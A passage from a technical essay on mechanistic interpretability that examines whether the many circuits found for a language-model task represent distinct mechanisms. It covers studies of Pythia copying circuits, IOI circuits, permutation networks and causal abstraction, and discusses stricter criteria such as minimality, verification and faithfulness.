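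More importantly, these subsets are sufficient to change an answer, but not necessarily to produce it. In the AND rule at (1, 1), changing either input flips the output, so there are two disjoint flipping subsets, but the only minimal sufficient subset contains both inputs. Flipping subsets correspond to the contrastive explanations from the section on input features. An answer with several disjoint flipping subsets may therefore have only one circuit, with several indispensable parts.

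An effect on the answer also doesn't show that the neurons carry information about it. In a separate experiment, Yavuz gave the smaller Qwen3-0.6B questions about capital cities and set 12 selected neurons to zero. The right answer's lead fell by 27%, while zeroing random neurons made almost no difference. But replacing the selected neurons' activations with their values from other capital questions also did almost nothing, because those values hardly vary between questions. Zeroing the neurons had removed a nearly constant signal that the model depends on for every question. Chen and colleagues also replace removed edges with zero, so some edges may be in their circuits because they preserve signals of this kind. Yavuz's group of neurons also contained alternatives. For eight of the ten questions, it had disjoint subsets that each did at least half as much damage when zeroed as the whole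 group did.

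## Are different circuits different mechanisms?

Two circuits that share few edges may be different mechanisms that produce the same output, or they may describe the same mechanism, with each including different edges that hardly matter. Counting shared edges can't distinguish these cases, so researchers have to compare what the circuits do.

### 75 circuits for copying a word

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues made this comparison in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, using a task whose rule never changes. Each prompt contains five random words, a target word, ten more random words, and then the first five again. The model should then output the target word. In four conditions, all the words in a prompt came from one *frequency band*, a group of words about equally common in the training text. A control condition mixed the four bands.

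They tested five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. For each model and condition, they ran the edge-removal method ACDC on three separate sets of prompts, which gave 75 circuits.

| Model | Overlap of circuits from the same band | Overlap of circuits from different bands | Transfer efficiency (explained below) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 79.5% | 76.3% | 81.4% |
| Pythia-160M | 58.9% | 55.7% | 92.6% |
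| Pythia-410M | 44.6% | 43.0% | 96.4% |
| Pythia-1B | 47.8% | 46.5% | 94.4% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 38.5% | 36.6% | 97.0% |

The circuits alone are weak evidence that the models copy rare and common words differently. Circuits from the same frequency band overlapped 1.3 to 3.2 percentage points more than circuits from different bands. This difference was statistically reliable in every model, and in the four larger models the circuits for rarer words were also bigger. But the difference in overlap was small, and even two searches within the same band found circuits that differed in many edges.

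To see whether the differences matter, Bayat Makou and colleagues started from the *universal core*, the edges found in all five conditions. They added the edges specific to one condition $b$ and measured how much accuracy rose on that condition ($\Delta_b$) and on each other condition $b'$ ($\Delta_{b \to b'}$). Transfer efficiency is the average rise elsewhere divided by the rise at home:

$$\text{TE}(b) = \frac{\frac{1}{4}\sum_{b' \neq b} \Delta_{b \to b'}}{\Delta_b}.$$

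A value of 1 means the added edges help equally on all bands, and a value near 0 means they help only on their own band. In Pythia-1.4B, the added edges raised accuracy by 75.6 points on their own band and 73.3 points on other bands, while the same number of random edges raised it by one point.

It isn't clear exactly which edges the test added to the core. The paper defines them as edges found in one condition only, but in every model, adding them raises performance on a circuit's own band by the whole gap between the core and the complete circuit. The test therefore seems to have added all of a circuit's edges outside the core, including some that other bands share. If so, the efficiencies show that complete circuits transfer well, but they are weaker evidence about the edges unique to one band.

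Between 87% and 93% of the unique edges turned up in only one of the three searches for their band, compared with 8–19% of the core's edges. The unique edges scored 0% by themselves, while the edges shared by at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the complete circuits' performance in every model above 70 million parameters. The core also contained most of the heads that are known to copy repeated sequences. By a separate measure of importance, most of the unique edges ranked too low to be included in a circuit of that size, so small differences between prompts could determine which ones ACDC kept.

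A small advantage of 1.6 to 2.9 points remained for a circuit's own band. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute it to resampling, their ablation method, because it disappeared when they set removed edges to zero instead. I would put less weight on that check because, with zero ablation, the added edges raised accuracy by less than half a point in the three largest models, which left almost no room for an advantage to show. When they replaced removed edges with average values, the advantage in those models was 5 to 7 points, though not statistically significant. Some weak specialization is still possible.

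### Swapped states and a planted difference

Bayat Makou and colleagues also copied the residual stream at the last word of one prompt into a run on a prompt from another band, and checked whether the model then gave the first prompt's answer. Models above 70 million parameters did so at least 94% of the time, and the rate was almost the same when both prompts came from the same band.

The swap result is limited evidence that the bands share a mechanism, because it comes from the layer where the swap worked best, usually at or near the end of the model. By then the residual stream may already contain the answer, so a successful swap shows that the bands store the answer in the same form, but not that they reached it in the same way. The bands do differ in timing, with the models settling on common words 61–72% of the way through their layers and on rare words 78–90% of the way through.

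To check that their method could detect a real difference between mechanisms, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. A cue at the start of each prompt determined whether the model should copy a word from the prompt or answer from a memorized table. Seven models learned both rules. In six of these, ablating the attention heads after the first layer impaired copying but not recall from the table, and ablating the MLPs did the reverse. The researchers therefore knew that these six models had two mechanisms before searching for any circuits.

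| | Word copying, different bands | Two rules |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap between conditions | 37–76% | 21% |
| Transfer efficiency | 81–97% | −6% |

The method detected the difference in all six models, so its failure to find one between frequency bands is some evidence that there isn't one. But the control had different mechanisms for different inputs, so it doesn't test whether the method can detect two mechanisms that handle the same inputs. Suppose a model had two independent copying routes, and ACDC happened to keep one for rare words and the other for common words. Both circuits would copy any word, so transfer would be perfect even though the mechanisms were different.

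Two findings count against that possibility here. The widely shared edges account for nearly all of the copying, and removing any one of the 75 circuits from the whole model reduced accuracy to 0.44% or less. If the model had a complete spare route outside the removed circuit, it would have kept copying. Routes that share some essential edges but separate elsewhere are harder to rule out. Bayat Makou and colleagues say that their evidence is consistent with several independent pathways, but that only ablating several circuits together would establish them.

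### Testing edges or whole sources

The shared core looks much better under a looser test. *Edge-level* evaluation keeps only the connections that the search selected. *Source-level* evaluation, the looser test, keeps all of a component's outgoing connections if the search selected at least one of them. Most circuit studies use some version of it, according to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*.

A network in which $A_1$ and $A_2$ each feed $B_1$ and $B_2$, and both $B$s feed the output, has six edges. One circuit keeps $A_1 \to B_1$, $A_2 \to B_2$ and the two output edges. Another keeps $A_1 \to B_2$, $A_2 \to B_1$ and the output edges. They share only the output edges, but each uses all four components as sources. Source-level evaluation therefore restores the entire network in both cases, so both circuits get a perfect score even if neither works with only its own four edges.

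In the Pythia models, the universal core scored between 12% and 62% at the edge level and between 51% and 99% at the source level. The largest difference was in Pythia-1.4B, which scored 12% at the edge level and about 97% at the source level. The model needed some of the edges that only three or four conditions shared, as well as those common to all five. A researcher who used only the looser source-level test would have concluded that the common edges were enough.

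Source-level scores can therefore hide both failures and differences between circuits. They are still a useful upper limit on how well a set of connections could perform, but they don't show that the selected connections account for the performance.

### Three edges in the name task

Chen and colleagues avoid this problem because they tested their circuits at the edge level. They found 20 circuits for the IOI task and concluded that even a weak version of the single-mechanism view fails, because no component is indispensable. Their own figures complicate that conclusion.

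| What they kept | Accuracy on IOI |
|---|---|
| The 11 edges common to all 20 circuits | over 90% |
| Three of those edges | 86.7% |
| The 20 circuits without those three edges | 52.3% on average |
| The whole model without one of the three | 99.8–99.9% |
| The whole model without any two | 31.3–31.6% |
| The whole model without all three | 31.2% |

The first three rows are good evidence for a common core. The circuits had 928 edges on average, but removing the same three edges reduced their performance almost to guessing. Chen and colleagues also searched for new circuits without those edges and found none that scored above 80% on the full task. So the 20 circuits are not independent ways of doing IOI, even though most of their edges differ.

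The fourth row shows that the whole model still works when any one of the three edges is removed, but the next row shows that it fails when all three are removed together. This is the pattern from the earlier section on backups, where damage appears only once two parts are removed.

The three edges form a chain from the input to the first MLP, then to an attention head in layer 10, and then to the output. Cutting a second edge lowers accuracy by 68 points, even though cutting the first should already have disabled the chain. The edges must therefore also matter through their effects on other parts of the model, which the chain doesn't describe.

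Without the three edges, the rest of the model scores 31%, well below the 50% expected from guessing between two names, though Chen and colleagues describe it as close to chance. The damaged model still distinguishes the names to some extent, but it picks the wrong one more often.

The three-edge circuit could also score well without working like the model. Wang and colleagues classed this attention head as a *negative name mover*, which lowers the scores of the names it attends to. The circuit keeps the input that determines what the head copies but zeroes the inputs that determine where it attends, so the head must give every position equal weight. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", it would lower the score of "John" twice and that of "Mary" once, leaving "Mary" with the higher score. If this is right, the circuit penalises whichever name occurs more often.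 The three edges would then be a common shortcut under zero ablation, and not necessarily the core of what the whole model does.

The last argument from Chen and colleagues splits the task by prompt form. IOI prompts are either ABBA or BABA, where A is the correct name and B is the repeated one. The sentence about Mary and John is ABBA, and "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" is BABA. Chen and colleagues searched on each form separately and found sparse circuits that worked without any of the three edges.

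This shows that the edges are avoidable on each half of the task, but each half is easier than the whole. The correct name comes first in every ABBA prompt and second in every BABA prompt. A circuit could therefore succeed on ABBA prompts by always outputting the first name, without detecting which name is repeated. The full task mixes the two forms, which rules out that shortcut. The split circuits would be better evidence of alternative mechanisms if each also worked on the other form.

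### The same heads with different cues

Some independent evidence suggests that GPT-2 small handles the two forms differently. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) traces a separate circuit for every prompt instead of one for the task. For each attention head, the method takes what each earlier component contributed to where the head attends and splits it into separate directions. It then removes the most influential of these pieces until the head's attention drops below a threshold. The removed pieces are the head's *signals*, and the method traces each one back to the component that produced it.

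Franco and colleagues grouped the circuits by how many signals they shared. In GPT-2 small, the prompts split cleanly into ABBA and BABA groups. In Pythia-160M, they formed many smaller groups based on their wording, such as whether the sentence began with "While" or "Then". A researcher who extracts one circuit from a mixture of prompts would miss both patterns.

Many signals were the same in both of GPT-2's groups, but one of the main name mover heads received very different ones. In BABA prompts, four earlier heads marked the correct name with a signal that Franco and colleagues describe as "second item in a parallel pair", and the name mover used that signal to find the name. This can't work in ABBA prompts, where the correct name comes first, so the head relied on vaguer signals about repeated or mirrored structure. The same head therefore has the same function in both circuits but finds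 the name by different rules.

The evidence for the rules is weaker than the evidence for the groups. A language model both wrote and judged the descriptions of the signals, and 63% of GPT-2's signals passed a test of whether the description fitted them better than it fitted random text. Franco and colleagues call the interpretations suggestive. They also didn't test whether a circuit from one group works on the other group's prompts. However, *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) had already reported subtle differences between the two name orders, using learned features instead of these signals.

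An edge in an ordinary circuit shows that one component feeds another, but not what it sends. Whether or not two circuits have the same edges, their mechanisms can therefore be the same or different. Similarly, Franco and colleagues found that a multilingual model reused components for IOI in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese, but that some of the signals were specific to one language. Bayat Makou and colleagues acknowledge that their result doesn't cover differences inside a component.

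### Two algorithms for one multiplication table

Sometimes researchers agree about where a calculation happens but disagree about what it is. A well-known dispute concerns small networks that learn to combine permutations. There are 120 ways to reorder five objects, and doing one reordering after another is always equivalent to a single reordering. The network receives two permutations, $a$ and $b$, and must identify the combination $ab$. *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026) uses the same kind of task, with 40% of the 14,400 pairs in the training set, so a network can get the rest right only by learning the rule.

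Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that such networks use matrices. A *representation* $\rho$ assigns a matrix to each permutation so that multiplying the matrices matches combining the permutations. The proposed algorithm has three steps:

1. Look up the matrices $\rho(a)$ and $\rho(b)$.
2. Multiply them to get $\rho(ab)$.
3. Score each possible answer $c$ by $\operatorname{tr}\bigl(\rho(ab)\,\rho(c^{-1})\bigr)$, where the *trace* $\operatorname{tr}$ is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries and $c^{-1}$ undoes $c$. The score is highest when $c = ab$.

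A clock gives a simpler example. Each hour is a rotation of 30°, so 9 + 5 becomes 270° + 150° = 420°, which is the same as 60°. The score for hour $c$ is $2\cos(60° - 30°c)$. It is 2 for the correct answer, two o'clock; about 1.73 for one or three o'clock; and −2 for eight o'clock.

Chughtai and colleagues had several kinds of evidence. In their main network, two representations explained 84.8% of the variance in the output scores. The tables that encode the inputs used only 17 of 120 possible dimensions, exactly the number those two representations need. The researchers also extracted the entries of $\rho(ab)$ from the hidden neurons, and ablating what would be noise under the algorithm did not hurt the network's performance.

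Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, reverse-engineered networks trained on permutations of five and six objects and reached a different conclusion. In their account, the network breaks the problem down using subgroups and their *cosets*. For example, the 24 permutations that leave object 5 in place form a subgroup. Its cosets sort the 120 permutations into five sets of 24, according to where they send object 5. A network can identify $ab$ by determining which set it belongs to for each of the five objects.

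The two accounts are closer than they sound, which helps to explain how both could fit the data. We can write a permutation as a matrix with a 1 in row $i$ and column $j$ when it sends object $j$ to place $i$. Each entry then records membership of a coset. The more important of the two representations in Chughtai and colleagues' network is this matrix with a constant part removed, and its score for an answer $c$ is

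$$(\text{number of objects that } ab \text{ and } c \text{ send to the same place}) - 1.$$

The correct answer scores 4, and no other answer scores more than 2. A network that checked coset membership one object at a time and counted the matches would rank the answers the same way. Its output scores would fit the matrix account, and its input tables could too. Even finding $\rho(ab)$ in the hidden neurons wouldn't show which account is right, because knowing where $ab$ sends each object is enough to write down the matrix. The dispute is about how the hidden layer gets from $a$ and $b$ to $ab$, and most of the evidence concerns what comes before or after that step.

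In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) later described these networks in terms of another structure, which they call a $\rho$-set circuit. They tested this explanation with *compact proofs*, in which an explanation has to support a guarantee of the network's accuracy that takes less computation than checking every input. The test is demanding because an explanation that is vague about the hidden layer will usually give a poor guarantee.

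Even when the algorithm is known, researchers can disagree about how many mechanisms there are. Chughtai and colleagues found that networks with different random starting points used different representations. They took this as evidence for *weak universality*, the idea that networks follow the same principles but fill in the details somewhat arbitrarily. Two such networks share a mechanism if we describe it only as the three steps above, but not if we include the matrices. The description with the matrices is the relevant one for editing a network's weights.

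### Tests for sameness of mechanism

Four kinds of test help tell these cases apart. The table shows what we would expect from two circuits, $A$ and $B$, in an ideal case.

| Test | One mechanism found twice | Two routes for the same inputs | Different mechanisms for different inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Transfer*: run each circuit on the other's inputs | both work | both work | accuracy falls |
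| *Interchange*: copy an intermediate value from one run to another | the answer changes to match | the answer changes only if both routes use that value | the answer usually doesn't match |
| *Joint ablation*: remove the edges unique to $A$, then those unique to $B$, then both | little damage each time | serious damage only when both are gone | each removal damages its own inputs |
| *New inputs*: try prompts unlike those used in the search | same successes and errors | errors may differ | errors may differ |

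Transfer is the easiest test to run, and it would show whether an ABBA circuit just chooses the first name. Interchange is most useful when the copied value comes from the middle of the calculation, before the answer is fixed. For example, a researcher could copy the "second item" signal onto the first name in an ABBA prompt and see whether the name mover's attention shifts.

Only joint ablation, which removes both circuits together, can directly show whether the second circuit is a spare route or another description of the same route. When Chen and colleagues removed either of their two low-overlap IOI circuits, they also removed the 96 shared edges, so the result couldn't show whether the edges unique to each circuit formed separate routes. A better experiment would keep the shared edges and test three removals separately: the 1,062 edges unique to one circuit, the 1,193 unique to the other,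 and both sets together. Self-repair can make any single removal look harmless, so it would help to repeat the experiment with more than one kind of ablation.

Testing on new inputs can expose circuits that agree only on the prompts used to find them. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) applied this test to six language models. The study used 165 sentence patterns to identify a small set of directions in each model's activations that supports IOI, then tested those directions on 27 new patterns with 40 new names. It also compared the models after subtracting everything the task explained, since two models that both produce the right answer will correlate for that reason alone. The strongest remaining correlation was 0.65, compared with 0.29 when the prompts were shuffled. The models therefore share more than the answer, though their internal states are far from identical.

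*Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) tests Wang and colleagues' original IOI circuit on prompts that can repeat the correct name as well as the wrong one. These prompts would also be a good test of the three-edge circuit. If it works by penalising the more frequent name, it should stop favouring the correct name when both names appear twice, and it should choose the wrong name when the correct one appears more often.

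## Can stricter criteria single out one explanation?

Comparing circuits can show that two of them describe the same mechanism, but it doesn't reduce how many meet the criteria. Many researchers would prefer to tighten the criteria until only one explanation is left, which helps only if that explanation describes the model better than the ones removed.

### Four grades of minimality

Hadad and colleagues distinguish four definitions of a "minimal" circuit. Their six-component exclusive-or network, which computes $x_2$, is small enough that one can count the circuits that meet each definition.

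| Grade | Requirement | Circuits that meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | removing at least one of its components breaks it | 16 |
| Locally minimal | removing any single component breaks it | 8 |
| Minimal | no smaller circuit inside it works | 5 |
| Smallest | no working circuit has fewer components | 1 |

Of the 64 possible subsets, 16 compute $x_2$. The second grade removes the eight that include component 6, which always outputs 0. Three of the remaining eight contain component 1, which works alone, together with two or four components that cancel out. The third grade removes those three, and only component 1 by itself meets the last grade.

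The smallest circuit is no longer unique if we add two more copies of component 1. The new copies cancel each other, so the network still computes $x_2$, but it now has three smallest circuits with one component each. (Adding only one copy would cancel the original and leave the network with a constant output of 0.) Even in the original network, it is doubtful that the smallest circuit is the best explanation, because it leaves out components 2 to 5, which are all necessary.

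Finding the smallest circuit is also hard. A greedy search of the original network drops component 6 and then stops with five components, because removing any one of them breaks the circuit. Stronger grades of minimality take more tests. For a graph with 32,500 edges, like GPT-2 small's, a binary search finds a quasi-minimal circuit in about 15 tests, while repeated greedy passes could need over 500 million tests to find a locally minimal one. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, who introduced the quasi-minimal grade, showed in 2025 that many circuit-finding problems are computationally intractable even for simple feed-forward networks.

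Hadad and colleagues find a lower limit on circuit size, using the hitting-set relation from the section on input features. They look for small groups of components whose removal breaks the full network. If adding components can never break a circuit, every working circuit must contain at least one member of each group, so it can't be smaller than the smallest set that does. In some of their runs, the greedy search found a working circuit of exactly that size. This proves that no smaller circuit exists, but there may be others of the same size.

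### Guarantees over whole regions

Most circuit searches check the circuit on a sample of inputs. Hadad and colleagues instead combine the network and the circuit into one larger network with a shared input. They then use a *verifier*, a program that proves properties of networks, to prove that the two outputs stay within a tolerance of each other for every input in a small region around the chosen images. They compared circuits found this way with circuits found by sampling.

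| Dataset | Components in the network | Average size, sampled test | Sampled circuits that hold over the region | Average size, proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 31 | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 72 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 48 | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 |
| TaxiNet (runway images) | 8 | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 |

On every dataset, more than half of the sampled circuits fail on some input close to the images used to find them. The proved circuits hold for every input in that region and are only slightly larger. However, they take much longer to find, about 50 minutes on CIFAR-10 compared with a quarter of a second. The networks are also tiny by current standards.

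A second guarantee covers the values that replace the activations outside the circuit. The match must hold for every set of values those activations can have for inputs in a region, not just for zeros or averages. Circuits found using zeros or averages met this requirement between 33% and 63% of the time.

These guarantees exclude circuits that work only at the sampled points or with one particular replacement. The experiments don't show how many other circuits also meet the guarantees, because each search removes components in a fixed order and returns a single circuit. Hadad and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a circuit with both guarantees keeps them when components are added. A single greedy pass then gives a minimal circuit. One of the conditions is that components outside the circuit can take values from different inputs in any combination.

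In the exclusive-or network, that condition leaves only one minimal circuit, made up of components 1 to 5. If each component outside the circuit can vary independently, leaving out any of these five could flip the output. But this circuit contains every component that ever has any effect, much as the only set sufficient for all loan applicants contained every feature.

The strict test also doesn't remove real redundancy. If an OR gate combines two components that are both 1, each component alone is a minimal circuit with the guarantee.

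### When faithfulness prefers the worse circuit

Among circuits of the same size, the obvious choice is the most faithful one. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested whether this picks the circuit that best reproduces the model's behaviour. They scored faithfulness by how closely a circuit's output probabilities matched the model's, using *KL divergence*, which is 0 for a perfect match. Then, on new prompts, they replaced all activations outside the circuit with activations from other prompts and measured how often the circuit gave the model's answer. (For one task, which asks for a later year than the one in the prompt, they instead checked whether the answer was valid.) A pair of circuits is *misranked* when the one with the better faithfulness score does worse on the new prompts.

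They ran four discovery methods 30 times each on four language-model tasks and compared circuits of equal size.

| Discovery method | Misranked pairs | Average loss from choosing the higher score |
|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 1.8 points |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 1.1 points |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 0.9 points |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 2.0 points |

The losses are small. Each circuit had 100 test prompts with three sets of replacement activations, so a gap of one percentage point is three answers out of 300, and some of the reversals may be noise. Near-ties still make it hard to single out one circuit, because the faithfulness score has to separate candidates that behave almost identically.

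Using several faithfulness scores doesn't always identify the better circuit. In 1,354 of 15,948 comparisons (8.5%) among the circuits discovered for these tasks, the worse circuit scored better on all three faithfulness measures.

The choice of ablation can matter far more. In a separate experiment, Geng and colleagues made rival circuits by swapping components in and out of published ones. On the task about years, faithfulness misranked 4.4% of pairs when they replaced activations outside the circuit with values from other prompts, and 53.4% when they replaced them with zeros. In the pairs misranked with zeros, the circuit that faithfulness preferred was on average 25.5 points worse. These results show that the two kinds of ablation rank circuits very differently on this task. But the behavioural test used values from other prompts throughout, so the ranking with zeros is wrong partly by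 definition.

Geng and colleagues attribute misranking to *context distortion*, in which ablation changes the inputs that the circuit's own components depend on. Suppose circuit A adds 5 to the right answer's lead but needs an outside signal that is about the same on every prompt, while circuit B adds 3 without that signal. Replacing the signal with its value from another prompt leaves A working, so A scores higher. Replacing it with zero disables A, so B scores higher.

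To test this account, Geng and colleagues chose 100 pairs that were misranked on two separate sets of prompts and restored some of the outside signals to their values in the intact model. This reversed the wrong ranking in 96 pairs, and in 60 of those, restoring about 5% of the groups of outside connections was enough. The result supports their account, but they tried up to 50 random selections per pair, and the result would be easier to interpret if we knew how often the same search reverses a correct ranking. They don't propose restoration as a better score, because restored signals can carry information that the circuit couldn't compute itself. They add that a circuit can match the model's answers without recovering its mechanism, so even a perfect ranking by behaviour wouldn't show which explanation is right.

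### Matching every word instead of one answer

A circuit for the name task normally only has to score the right name above the wrong one. Chen and colleagues compared this with a stricter target, matching the model's probabilities for every word in its vocabulary. They used Edge Pruning for both and changed only the training objective.

| Task and target | Lowest overlap between two runs | Edges found in every run | Average edges | Average accuracy |
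|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, right answer only | 0.064 | 35 | 320 | 98.7% |
| IOI, all probabilities | 0.340 | 226 | 499 | 97.0% |
| Docstring, right answer only | 0.109 | 329 | 1,749 | 99.8% |
| Docstring, all probabilities | 0.344 | 1,570 | 3,428 | 88.3% |

The stricter target raises the lowest overlap about fivefold on IOI and threefold on Docstring, the task of completing argument names in Python documentation. Larger circuits overlap more by chance, but this explains little of the rise, because random circuits of the larger sizes would overlap by less than 1% on IOI and about 5% on Docstring.

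A richer target leaves fewer competing explanations. In the earlier example, six edges add 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 to the right name's lead, so the pairs {1, 6}, {2, 5} and {3, 4} each add 7. Suppose the same edges, in that order, also add 5, 1, 0, 2, 0 and 0 to another word's score. The three pairs then add 5, 1 and 2 to that score, so at most one of them can match the full model on both the lead and the score.

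It is less clear whether the surviving circuit is closer to the mechanism. Chen and colleagues call the stability "seeming", because the stricter target makes the search keep edges that preserve the overall output, whether or not they help with the task. The lower accuracy on Docstring fits this view. But the task-only target may be too permissive, since it accepts any shortcut that puts the right name ahead. Running the same search on unrelated text would be one way to find out. If most of the 226 shared edges turned up there too, they would be part of how the model predicts words in general rather than the mechanism for choosing a name.

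Even the stricter target doesn't produce a unique circuit. Two circuits of equal size with an overlap of 0.34 share only about half of their edges.

### A control for what the neurons carry

The usual check on a group of neurons is to compare it with a random group. Yavuz's experiment on capital cities, described earlier, shows how much a group can pass without explaining a particular answer. When zeroed, the 12 selected neurons passed this check and several stricter ones:

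- the effects of the individual neurons added up almost exactly;
- the effects of its subsets were nearly the same on rephrased questions;
- the same group reduced the lead by 24% on ten new questions;
- one neuron had the largest effect on all ten original questions, even with the two answer options swapped.

But replacing these neurons' values with those from other capital questions barely changed the lead, so the neurons can't contribute much to choosing Paris over Stockholm. Yavuz claims only to have found no evidence that they carry question-specific content on the questions tested.

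Replacing activations with values from a comparable question is a *content-matched control*. It is easy to run and rules out a kind of false explanation that random neurons can't expose. However, an effect in this control doesn't prove that the activations carry specific content. In the experiment that turned "Scar" into "Simba", copying values from an unrelated two-step question, instead of the matching simpler one, still typically reduced the right answer's lead by 85–92%. Much of the original effect may therefore come from disrupting the answer rather than supplying "Simba". The control also doesn't single out one group when several pass it.

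### Can any network implement any algorithm?

*Causal abstraction* sets a more ambitious standard, since the explanation has to be an algorithm that predicts what happens when researchers intervene on the model. Researchers check these predictions with the interchange test from the previous section, copying intermediate values between runs.

A variable rarely corresponds to a single neuron, so researchers use an *alignment map*, a reversible function that rewrites a layer's activations in new coordinates. They swap one or more of the new coordinates, convert back, and run the rest of the model. A common method, *distributed alignment search*, trains the map to make the model's answers match the algorithm's as often as possible.

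Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the map can be any reversible function, this test excludes almost nothing. Any algorithm for a task then fits any network that meets five conditions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as pieces of text are.
2. Every layer keeps enough information to distinguish all the inputs.
3. Every layer has some state that leads to each possible output.
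4. The network has room to lay out the algorithm's steps in order.
5. The network solves the task.

Because each input produces a distinct state, a sufficiently complicated map can act as a lookup table. For each combination of swapped values, it selects a state that produces the answer the algorithm predicts, so the predictions hold because of how the map was built.

Such maps can be learned in practice. Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia models against an algorithm for IOI with one variable, which records whether the repeated name was the first or second of the pair. With a flexible map, the algorithm matched 100% of the interventions even in models with random weights, which can't do the task. The theorem doesn't cover these random models, because they fail the fifth condition. The results suggest that the map itself can learn the task. Linear maps came close to a perfect match only once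 the model had finished training.

In reply to the theorem, *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) grants that every network may implement every algorithm in a minimal sense, but argues that only some of these algorithms are good explanations. A good explanation should predict what the system will do in new cases. Suppose a child sees a pair of shapes and a pair of faces, and has to say yes if both pairs match or both differ, and no if only one pair matches. If the child checks each pair for a match and then compares the two results, the same method should work when arrows replace the faces. An account that fits only the original pictures explains much less.

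Sutter and colleagues' own work provides some evidence for this reply. When the training and test prompts used different names, the flexible map failed on the new names. Testing on new cases therefore rules out many of the accounts that the theorem allows. But testing the networks' answers can't separate accounts that predict the same answer in every case, such as the matrix and coset accounts of the permutation networks.

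Another response is to allow only linear maps, on the assumption that models store information along straight lines. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that even linear maps can create a variable the model doesn't use.

Their argument needs two directions in a layer. One separates the inputs by some property but has no effect on the answer, and the other changes the answer but is the same for both groups. Call the model's position along them $d$ and $s$. Suppose $d$ is 1 for additions that carry a ten and −1 for the others, while $s$ is 0 for all of them, and raising $s$ by 1 adds 10 to the answer. The map uses the coordinates

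$$u = d + s, \qquad w = d - s.$$

In a sum without a carry, $u$ and $w$ are both −1. If we replace $u$ with its value from a sum with a carry, $u = 1$, converting back gives $d = (u+w)/2 = 0$ and $s = (u-w)/2 = 1$, so the answer rises by 10. The swap seems to have inserted a carry, although $d$ never influences $s$ when the model runs normally. Swapping $u$ between two sums that both carry changes nothing, as it should under the algorithm.

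The researchers found this pattern in Llama 3.1 8B, which solves over 99% of two-digit additions. They had failed to find a carry variable with rotations alone, but by following a rotation with a linear map of two coordinates, they found one that controlled the tens digit. Removing those two dimensions lowered accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing two random dimensions left it at about 99.1%. Another component could have compensated, so this doesn't prove that the model never uses those dimensions, but it makes the carry explanation hard to defend. With the same method, they made the gender of a sentence's subject control whether the verb was singular or plural, a rule that English doesn't have. They advise treating a high score on interventions as necessary but not sufficient.

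### Preferences and explanatory virtues

Some criteria rank explanations that are all correct. Audemard and colleagues proposed in 2022 using a description of the user's preferences to compute only the explanations that fit them best. Takemura, Otani and Inoue (2026) do this in *Formally Explaining Decision Tree Models with Answer Set Programming*, using a logic language that can both express such preferences and list every explanation.

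In the loan example, preferring fewer features rules out {age, purpose} but leaves {credit score} and {bank balance} tied. Preferring features that the applicant can change quickly might then select {bank balance}. This gives one answer, but it breaks the tie using a fact about the applicant rather than the model, and credit score alone is still enough for the model to approve the loan.

Some criteria also make an explanation easier to compute but can add unnecessary features. A random forest takes a vote among many decision trees, and proving that a set of features fixes the result can be very slow. *Trading Complexity for Sparsity in Random Forest Explanations* (2021) therefore proposes *majority reasons*, which are minimal sets of features that fix the individual votes of more than half of the trees. Suppose three trees compute "$x_1$ and $x_2$", "$x_1$ and not $x_2$", and "$x_1$". When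 $x_1$ is 1, two of the three trees vote 1 whatever $x_2$ is, so $x_1$ alone fixes the result. At (1, 1), however, the only majority reason is {1, 2}, because $x_1$ alone doesn't fix the vote of either of the first two trees. The criterion gives a single explanation here, but it includes $x_2$, which doesn't affect the forest's output.

Philosophers of science have a longer list of qualities that make one explanation better than another, called *explanatory virtues*. These include simplicity and *unification*, which means accounting for many phenomena with the same principles. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) applies these virtues to interpretability. It suggests comparing explanations by both accuracy and simplicity, but says how to measure simplicity is still an open question.

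Even with an agreed measure, such a comparison usually leaves several candidates. If simplicity means the number of edges, Chen and colleagues' three-edge circuit for IOI is far simpler than their 1,158-edge circuit, but its accuracy is 86.7%, compared with 100% for the larger one. Unification may be more useful, because an account that also predicts how the model handles other tasks makes more predictions that could prove wrong. This criterion would count against a circuit that works only on prompts where the right name comes first.

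### Training models that have fewer explanations

All these criteria apply to a model that has already been trained. Developers can also try to train models whose outputs have fewer possible explanations. In 2025, researchers at OpenAI trained small transformers in which most of the weights were zero, so each neuron had only a few connections. For several simple tasks, they could then isolate circuits small enough for people to understand. The sparser models were less capable for their size, and the researchers had trouble scaling the approach up while keeping the circuits readable.

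Sparse training limits the number of weights, which leaves a network with fewer connections and so fewer subgraphs. It should also tend to remove duplicate features. If a model computes the same feature twice and combines the copies with an OR rule, deleting one copy frees some weights without changing any output. But sparse training can't remove alternatives that come from the task itself. Any accurate model of "$x_1$ OR $x_2$" has two minimal sufficient subsets at (1, 1), however few weights it has.

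Small circuits aren't necessarily unique either. To test this directly, researchers could run Chen and colleagues' overlap-penalised search on a sparse model and an ordinary one of similar ability, and check whether the sparse model has fewer accurate circuits that share few edges. A positive result would help developers who can choose how they train their models. As with models trained to select their own input features, we would learn little from it about the ordinary models already in use.

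## How can many explanations be combined into one account?

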